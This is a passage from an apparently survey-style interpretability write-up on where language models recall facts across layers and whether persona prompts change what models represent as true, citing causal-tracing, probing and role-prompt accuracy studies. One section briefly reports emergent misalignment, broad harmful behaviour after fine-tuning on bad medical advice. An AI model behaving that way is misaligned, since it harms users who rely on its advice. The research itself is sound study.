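The early site also appears in newer models, though not always in the MLPs. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced the recall of 100 facts in each of 17 models. In the GPT and Llama models, early MLPs at the subject's last token again had the largest effects. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, early attention mattered more, with the effect concentrated in the fourth of 28 layers. In one follow-up test, however, corrupting those attention outputs barely changed the result. When Choe and colleagues switched off five layers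 at a time, attention again mattered more than the MLPs. The evidence that the site is early is therefore stronger than the evidence for which component is responsible.

Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, found both the early subject site and the late final-token site in a Llama 2 model. Both remained after the model was also trained on speech, but the effects were much weaker when the prompt was spoken.

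Mixture-of-experts models at first seem to support the late-layer view. They replace each MLP with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router selects a few for each token. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the subject, then restored the selected experts' combined output one layer at a time and measured how much this widened the gap between the logits of the true answer and a false one. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring this output at layer 44 of 48 widened the gap by 0.90, compared with 0.59 for the next-best layer. In Mixtral-8x7B, layers 19 and 21 of 32 had the largest effects, widening the gap by 0.46 and 0.50.

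In Qwen3, a single expert in layer 44 accounted for about half of the gain. The effect was specific to the fact, since the same expert's output from a different fact did not help. But Lu and colleagues restored activations only at the last prompt token, so their experiment could not have detected an early site at the subject. The restored output also came from a run with an undisturbed subject, so attention may already have brought "Paris" to the last token by layer 44, and the expert may only have strengthened it. Lu and colleagues say that these effects do not show where the knowledge is stored.

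A late peak can also be an artefact of restoring many layers together. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words anywhere in a text and can attend in both directions. In the 32-layer LLaDA-8B, they hid the subject and restored its activations in windows of ten layers. The effect peaked at layers 0 to 8 and again at layers 18 to 25. When they tested layers one at a time, no MLP in either range had an effect above about 3%. Restoring attention in layer 0 and the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 together recovered 94% of the lost probability. Guo and colleagues conclude that the late layers pass on what the early ones have retrieved.

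In LLaDA, early attention also mixes the wording of the question into the subject's vector. An ordinary model uses causal masking, so it can mix in only words that come before the subject. A role prompt does come before it, so the model could mix "artist" into the vector at "Golgi" before or while its MLPs add facts about the Golgi. None of these recall studies tested whether this happens.

### When the answer becomes readable

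In studies that read predictions at the end of the prompt, the answer appears later. Gupta and colleagues recorded the layer at which a correct answer first reached the top of the corrected early-exit predictions. For one-token facts, this was around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, and for the first token of longer answers it was around layer 25 in both. Both models have 32 layers. Words such as "the" reached the top at about layer 5. The answer appears between the middle of the model and the start of its last quarter, but only at the position where the model is about to write it. The MLPs at the subject may have contributed to retrieval many layers earlier.

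A fact, such as a property of a chemical element, can be present in a model's activations before it becomes a likely output. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, gave Llama models prompts about the first 50 elements and trained probes on the last token's activations. The probes could estimate properties such as atomic number well from the middle layers, but with plain early exit, "12" for magnesium became a likely next token only in much later layers of Llama-3-8B. If any test elements also appeared in a probe's training data, the probe might have done well partly by recognising those elements.

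Lei and Cooper also intervened at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers. They replaced the last token's vector with one calculated by placing the elements on a spiral, without using the target element's own activation. In the best versions, more than 70% of the atomic numbers the model then gave were within two of the target. The model could therefore use such a vector, inserted a quarter of the way through its layers, to produce an approximately correct fact.

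The expected next word also affected what their probes could read in late layers. When the prompt was a full question, so that the model would begin its reply with a word like "The", an element's group in the periodic table became harder to read in the later layers than when the next token was the answer itself. When the prompt was about atomic number, the group was readable up to the middle layers and then faded. Late layers at the last token seem to keep mainly the information needed to predict the next word. If a role makes the model start with "As an artist", the late layers could contain less about the Golgi apparatus at that point, even though the model can still recall it a few words later.

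Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, trained probes to identify the correct option in multiple-choice questions. On two science benchmarks that mostly test knowledge, probe accuracy rose through the middle and late layers of a Llama, a Qwen and an OLMo model. On logic and mathematics questions, accuracy stayed close to what always guessing the most common option would achieve, except in Qwen2.5-7B, where it rose from around layer 20 of 28. These results fit late retrieval of facts, but the probes tested for the correct option at the last token, and a model can retrieve a fact before matching it to an option. Wang and colleagues make no causal claim.

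### Knowledge low, reasoning high

Some recent studies place knowledge retrieval in the lower layers instead. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared two modes, answering quickly and reasoning first, in a Qwen 7B and a LLaMA 8B model. The similarity between the two modes' internal representations, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), stayed level in the lower layers and fell in the higher ones. The paper concludes that lower layers retrieve knowledge and higher layers adjust the reasoning.

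As with roles, a fall in CKA doesn't show whether the later layers are recalling facts, reasoning or choosing words. Similarity in the lower layers doesn't show that they retrieve knowledge either, because they would be just as similar if they only processed the words of the same question.

Removing layers gives more direct evidence. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing middle or deep layers from models including Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3.1-8B sharply reduced their accuracy on school mathematics problems. So late layers matter for some reasoning tasks, but a removed layer may have served several purposes. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), mainly about Qwen3, reports a different division, in which the outermost layers at both ends mostly preserve and pass on features of the input, while the middle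 layers combine information.

### Words in the early layers, grammar in the late ones

The other half of the division, that early layers process words, has good causal support. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took words that Llama2-7B normally reads as one token and split them in two. They then compared the vector at the last piece with the vector of the whole word at layer 30 of 32. The split "po" + "or" was very close to "poor" (cosine similarity 0.91), while "err" + "or" was not close to "error" (0.48). Among the fifth of words with the highest similarity, the model's top prediction for what came next matched that of the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the fifth with the lowest.

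Busigin and Pinter use pairs like these to separate the effects of attention and the MLP. "Poor" and "error" end in the same piece, so at that position they differ only in what attention brings from the first piece. Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer) from the "poor" run into the "error" run moved the result towards "poor", and across more than 6,000 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap. In pairs that share the first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one.

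Removing any single MLP's output after layer 3 made almost no difference. In twelve models from eight families, the joining happened mainly in the first 6 to 30% of layers. The experiments left out words that a tokenizer can only represent in pieces, including many rare names. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) covers names and reports that the last token of a multi-token word or name loses information about the individual tokens in the early layers of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. This is what one would expect if the model had replaced the pieces with a single unit.

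Language models join the pieces of a name and recall facts about it in overlapping layers, and both steps rely on MLPs at the name's last token. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes an "inner lexicon" in which a model may store and retrieve the same word at more than one layer. Early MLPs also do more than join pieces, since the first MLP had a large effect on the role words that Poonia and Jain patched, which were all single tokens.

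Late layers also carry grammatical information. In Greek, a verb can come before or after its subject without changing the sentence's meaning. In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) used 128 Greek sentences to train probes that distinguish the two orders in the 32-layer Llama-Krikri-8B. The probes could detect word order in the early layers, did so best in the middle ones, and were close to chance by the end. A probe trained on layers 20 to 31 gave reversed rankings when applied to the early layers, and the signs of the probes' weights flipped around layer 22. Zacharopoulos and colleagues conclude that late layers recode word order towards the usual subject-first form rather than just losing it.

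The late-layer probe labelled nearly every sentence as subject-first, including 99.3% of verb-first sentences and 98.0% of those that really were subject-first. A general change in the size of the activations between early and late layers could cause this, because the probe used only the activations' mean, variance and two other summary statistics. The reversed rankings are better evidence than these percentages, since they don't depend on where the probe draws the line between the two labels. The study included no intervention, so it doesn't show that the model uses the recoded information, but it does give a reason not to treat every late-layer difference as a difference in knowledge.

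### How far the division holds

The first few layers join words, but MLPs in the early third of the model are also already adding facts at the subject's tokens. Most of the processing at those tokens seems to be finished by about the middle of the model. This fits the layer-skipping experiments of Csordás and colleagues, in which late layers mattered little at earlier tokens. Late layers retrieve knowledge, at most, at the last prompt token and the tokens of the answer. There, attention in the middle and late layers selects the attribute, and late MLPs or experts strengthen it.

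A late role effect could therefore be an effect on retrieval, if the role changes which attribute attention selects, but it could equally be a change in the answer's opening word, grammar or confidence. A role that changed what the model associates with the Golgi apparatus should act earlier, at the tokens of the question. To distinguish these cases by patching, a researcher could supply the same opening to the answer in both an artist run and a scientist run, then copy the vector at the end of "Golgi apparatus" from the artist run into the scientist run at around layer 15 of 32. If the prediction of the fact moved towards the artist run's prediction, the role would have changed what the model had gathered about the subject. If it moved only when the researcher copied attention outputs at the last token, the role would more likely have changed which attribute attention selected.

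## Whether a role changes what a model knows or only what it says

A model playing Charles Darwin may write that an invisible aether carries light. It could be treating the claim as true, or treating it as false and writing it because Darwin would have. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tried to tell these cases apart with a truth probe. They had Llama 3.3 70B (80 layers) and Qwen 3 8B (36 layers) play 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, including Darwin, Ada Lovelace and Thucydides, and five were types, such as a 1930s radio engineer.

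The role prompts changed Llama's answers. Llama gave 25 answers per persona to questions about the persona's name, birthplace, occupation and so on, and all of them were in character. Its answers to broader questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, averaged 59 out of 100 for being in character. But the probe readings moved very little towards "true".

### False claims that Darwin would have believed

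The probe computes a score s = w·h + b from the residual stream vector h. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted the weights w and the constant b without a persona, on 800 true and 800 false statements, so that true statements score higher. They then put new statements in the user's turn, with and without a role prompt, and read the score at each statement's last token.

For each persona, the main comparison uses two sets of 120 statements that are false today. One set contains errors that the persona would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. The other contains claims on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. If a role simply raised the score of every false claim, both sets would rise together. The researchers therefore measure

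G = (B_role − B_none) − (F_role − F_none)

where B is the average score of the believed errors and F that of the rejected ones. At layer 56 of Llama, role prompts produced a gap G of +0.86, and the gap was positive for all 15 personas.

G can be positive even if nothing moves towards "true", as the changes at layer 30 illustrate:

| Kind of statement | Change in score under a role prompt |
|---|---|
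| Simple facts, true in every era | −2.38 |
| Obvious falsehoods | −1.99 |
| False, and the persona would have rejected it | −1.88 |
| True, but the persona could not have known it | −1.73 |
| True, and the persona would have accepted it | −1.61 |
| False, but the persona would have believed it | −0.91 |

The gap here is −0.91 − (−1.88), or +0.97, even though the scores for the believed errors fell. The drop in every row probably has little to do with truth, because a change in chat formatting can shift all of a probe's scores together. But the scores for the believed errors rose relative to those for the other statements, and their distance from the truths that the persona would have accepted shrank by 0.70.

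The table is less reliable than the result for layer 56. The probe was trained on plain text, and the team checked whether it still worked on ordinary statements in chat format. At layer 56, it ranked a true statement above a false one in 92% of pairs. At layers 24 to 30, it did no better than chance.

The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. If the scores are log-odds, as they are elsewhere in the study, a rise of 0.86 would increase a claim's probability of being true from 10% to about 21%. For Qwen, Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. On that scale, the gap under role prompts was only +0.033 and was positive for nine of the 15 personas.

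Part of Llama's gap may not depend on the particular persona. In another version of the experiment, the team replaced the role prompt with 32 first-person facts from the persona's biography, which gave a gap of +0.88 at layer 30. Facts from other personas' biographies gave +0.67, and encyclopaedia-style facts, such as ones about Antarctica, gave about +0.33. In Qwen, only the matching biography gave a positive gap. The team did not run these controls for role prompts.

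### Challenging the model's claims

Sturgeon and colleagues also made the models assert the persona's false beliefs and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." For this test, they fine-tuned a version of Llama for each persona on 300 in-character answers and kept the role prompt. These versions defended the persona's false beliefs only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements the persona would have accepted and 0.5% for false claims the persona would have rejected. Models with only a role prompt defended the persona's false beliefs even less often.

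The modesty written into the Darwin prompt doesn't fully explain why the model backs down when experts disagree. The prompt describes a modest naturalist who acknowledges uncertainty, so backing down is in character. But modesty alone would make the model back down from true claims about as often as from false ones, and it backed down from true claims much less often.

Some kinds of training had larger effects. Training on bad medical advice produced emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad data. In Llama, this moved the probe's score for false claims about historical atrocities towards "true" by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for the persona's beliefs after the in-character fine-tuning. The model also defended 56% of its false claims. Open Character Training, which trains a model on a written description of a character,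 moved the probe's score by only 0.12, but the model defended 62% of the persona's false beliefs.

The +0.28 shift comes from the two types of claim that moved most. The average shift across all 13 types tested, including ordinary facts as a control, is about +0.11. Emergent misalignment therefore changed how the model represents certain subjects much more than how it represents truth in general. Still, the comparison shows that the same kind of probe can detect a considerably larger change than role-play produced.

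### Why the political probes moved further

The political roles that Kozlowski and colleagues tested seem to have had a much stronger effect, since a single sentence in the system prompt reversed probe readings on contested claims. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Historical personas | Political roles |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the role affects | outdated science and history | current disputes, such as election fraud |
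| Probe training | plain text | chat format, empty system prompt |
| Token position | end of the statement | end of the prompt, just before the answer |
| Layer in Llama 70B | 56 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
| Layer in Qwen 3 8B | 24 of 36 | 33 of 36 |
| Measure | change relative to similar false claims | probability of "true" |

(The Llama models are versions 3.3 and 3.1.)

Layer depth is an unlikely explanation. The political probe is at an earlier layer than the historical one in Llama but at a later layer in Qwen, and the difference between political roles appeared by about the middle layer in all eight models.

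Token position probably matters more. At the end of the prompt, the model is preparing its reply, so a probe there may partly detect whether the model is about to agree. Lampinen and colleagues trained a factuality probe on questions with no other context, then told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of every real answer. After a few examples, the probe rated wrong answers as more factual than right ones. They suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was expected to give. Adding opposite-day examples to the probe's training data made it more robust to the game.

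Kozlowski and colleagues included no such examples, so their probes may have picked up expected agreement as well as truth. Uncontroversial facts can't reveal the difference, because a liberal and a conservative would both agree that *2001: A Space Odyssey* is science fiction. However, this explanation is unlikely to account for everything. Even the more robust probe reversed on the subject of a role-play conversation, such as whether the model is conscious. (It changed much less when the context was explicitly a science fiction story.)

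The topics differ too. A language model's training data contains many confident statements on both sides of current political disputes, whereas modern texts mostly mention the aether to say that it does not exist. Even the political roles had limited effect on better-established matters. In the conservative role, Llama 3.1 8B rarely denied climate change, and the probes still rated many conservative factual claims as untrue.

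Calibration explains only some of the difference. Under the conservative role, the median probability for liberal factual claims fell from 86% to well below 50%, a drop of more than 1.8 in log-odds. That is about twice the historical gap of 0.86. The comparison is rough because two probes with different training don't share an exact scale, but the political effect does look larger.

The results therefore conflict less than they seem to. In both studies, the role raises the probe readings of claims that suit it relative to those of claims that don't. Kozlowski and colleagues found that ordinary facts mostly keep their readings, and the historical personas didn't make old errors read as true. The results still differ on how far a role can move the reading of a disputed claim. A researcher could settle this by testing Qwen 3 8B with both kinds of role and both kinds of claim, using the same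 probe at both token positions.

### Accuracy with expert and low-knowledge roles

If expert roles improved retrieval, they might also make answers more accurate. Later tests mostly support Zheng and colleagues' finding that they don't do so reliably. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), one of the broadest tests, covered nine open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters and 27 tasks in factual questions, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the type of expert, an expert role improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78 to 100% of the tasks. The highest share of tasks improved was 37%, for Llama-3.1-70B when the role named a fairly specific field, such as ancient history.

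The expert's field made little difference. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared expert roles in the subject of the question, in a related subject and in an unrelated one, and each step closer to the subject raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on average. If the role of biologist gave the model access to biology it otherwise could not reach, the model should have done clearly worse on biology questions in the role of historian.

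More specialised roles helped slightly more, by 0.8 points per step from a broad to a niche field. But another model wrote each role after seeing the question. A role such as "expert in properties of the ceiling function" therefore contains a hint about the question's topic, and the same hint might help without a role.

Low-knowledge roles produced a clearer pattern in some models. The prompts described people ranging from "uneducated" to graduate-educated. In the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy rose with the role's level of education in 51 to 88% of the tasks. The smaller models and all the Qwen models mostly showed no significant relation. On average, each additional level of education raised accuracy by 0.7 points, or about 3.5 points across the whole scale.

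Irrelevant details, such as a name or favourite colour, also changed accuracy significantly in 14 to 59% of the tasks, usually for the worse and in one case by almost 30 points. These figures exaggerate the typical effect because they use the worst of 12 names or six colours. But a prompt such as "Your favorite color is green" gives a model no reason to act less knowledgeable, so the results suggest that some of the loss under any role comes simply from changing the prompt.

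Hu and colleagues found larger losses on MMLU:

| Model | No added role | Matched role | Average of 12 roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

They scored each question by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D, so the models could not lose points by declining to answer. But Llama's drop of 22 points is probably not a loss of knowledge either. The matched role was a helpful assistant for both social sciences and a mixed group of "other" subjects. With that role, Llama scored 68.0% on the mixed group but 21.8% on social sciences, less than the 25% expected from guessing. Being told to act as a helpful assistant should not make a model forget economics and psychology in particular. The prompt may have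 disturbed how the model assigns probabilities to the letters, which would lower its score even if it knew the answers.

Expert roles are more useful when presentation is part of the task. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, the best-matched expert role raised GPT-4o mini's average score across six qualities from 4.38 to 4.40 out of five on requests for advice, but lowered it from 4.44 to 4.32 on requests for an explanation. The matched role helped in medicine and psychology, while the plain prompt did better in finance, law, science and technology. Accuracy was practically identical with a generic expert role (4.052) and the plain prompt (4.054). The matched roles also made answers longer and more cautious, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the model that graded the answers may have wrongly scored some of that as expertise.

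Average scores can hide questions on which a role helps. Kim, Yang and Jung (2026), in *Persona Switch*, generated each step of an answer with and without a role and kept the version in which the model was more confident. This raised accuracy by up to 5.13% over other methods, so prompts with and without a role seem to have partly different strengths. But choosing between two attempts can improve accuracy even without a role, so the gain doesn't show that the role helped the model retrieve new facts.

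### Declining, playing ignorant and failing to retrieve

A wrong or missing answer under a role can have at least three causes.

When GPT-3.5 was given the role of an artist, it declined to answer the question about the Golgi apparatus. A test that forces the model to choose an option prevents it from declining. If accuracy then recovers, the model could retrieve the answer all along.

When a model plays Darwin in 1882, it denies all knowledge of DNA. Sturgeon and colleagues' prompt listed DNA and molecular biology among the things Darwin did not know, so the model was following instructions. A forced-choice question can't show whether it still has the knowledge, because a model that plays the part well will choose a wrong option. A truth probe can help in principle. If the role had removed the knowledge, probe scores should fall more for modern truths than for truths that Darwin accepted.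 At layer 30, the scores fell by about the same amount (1.73 and 1.61), although the probe was unreliable there.

**Failing to retrieve.** In this case, the model tries to answer and the role calls for competence, but the answer is wrong. In the closest example, Hu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a role, it correctly answered 35/36. Given the role of a mathematician, it claimed that nine outcomes total less than 3, when only one does. A mathematician has no reason to decline or feign ignorance. But this is a single answer, and the mistake is in counting rather than recalling a fact.

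The dice question also shows why changed wording and changed knowledge are hard to separate in longer answers. If a role changes how the model begins its answer, for example by making it set out a formula too early, that opening may lead it to a different result even though its knowledge is the same. This cannot happen with a one-word answer.

### Selecting facts or filtering them

Two mechanisms could explain how a model can play Darwin without treating Darwin's errors as true. The role might change which stored claims the model retrieves, so that a question about light brings up the aether instead of modern physics. Or the model might retrieve the modern answer as usual, then withhold or replace it because of the role.

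When the model plays Darwin, it mentions the aether, which favours the view that a role selects what the model retrieves. A filter on the model's answers could explain why it denies knowing about DNA, but not why it mentions the aether, which it has to retrieve from what it learned about Victorian science. So a role can change which fact a model recalls without changing which facts it represents as true. Sturgeon and colleagues similarly suggest that the model already contains historical characters from its training, and that a role prompt picks one of them and leaves modern knowledge intact. They found no significant sign that role prompts lower the scores of truths the persona would have rejected, such as germ theory for someone from an earlier period. But they ran this test at layer 30, where the probe may have missed a real drop.

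A filter explains refusals more simply, and it can also account for the low-knowledge roles. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried telling models that irrelevant details should not affect the quality of their answers, having them answer once before taking on the role, or both. In two of the largest models tested, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, these measures overall brought accuracy under irrelevant names and colours closer to normal, so the models evidently still had much of the knowledge they had failed to use. In smaller models, the same measures did not help and often made accuracy worse.

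The evidence for selection is weakest for expert roles. The Darwin prompt calls for content that an ordinary answer would leave out. But a biologist and a helpful assistant should give the same answer about the Golgi apparatus, so there is nothing different to select. This may be why the expert's field matters so little for accuracy.

Truth probes can't distinguish selection from filtering because they test recognition, not recall. Tracking the answer through the layers could distinguish them. A researcher would ask the Darwin persona what carries light through space, begin its reply with "Light travels through", and use a corrected early-exit readout to follow the probabilities of the modern answer and of "aether". With filtering, the probability of the modern answer should rise and then fall in the last layers. With selection, "aether" should be more probable than the modern answer from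 the point where attention brings an answer to the last token, which in most recall studies is in the middle or later layers.
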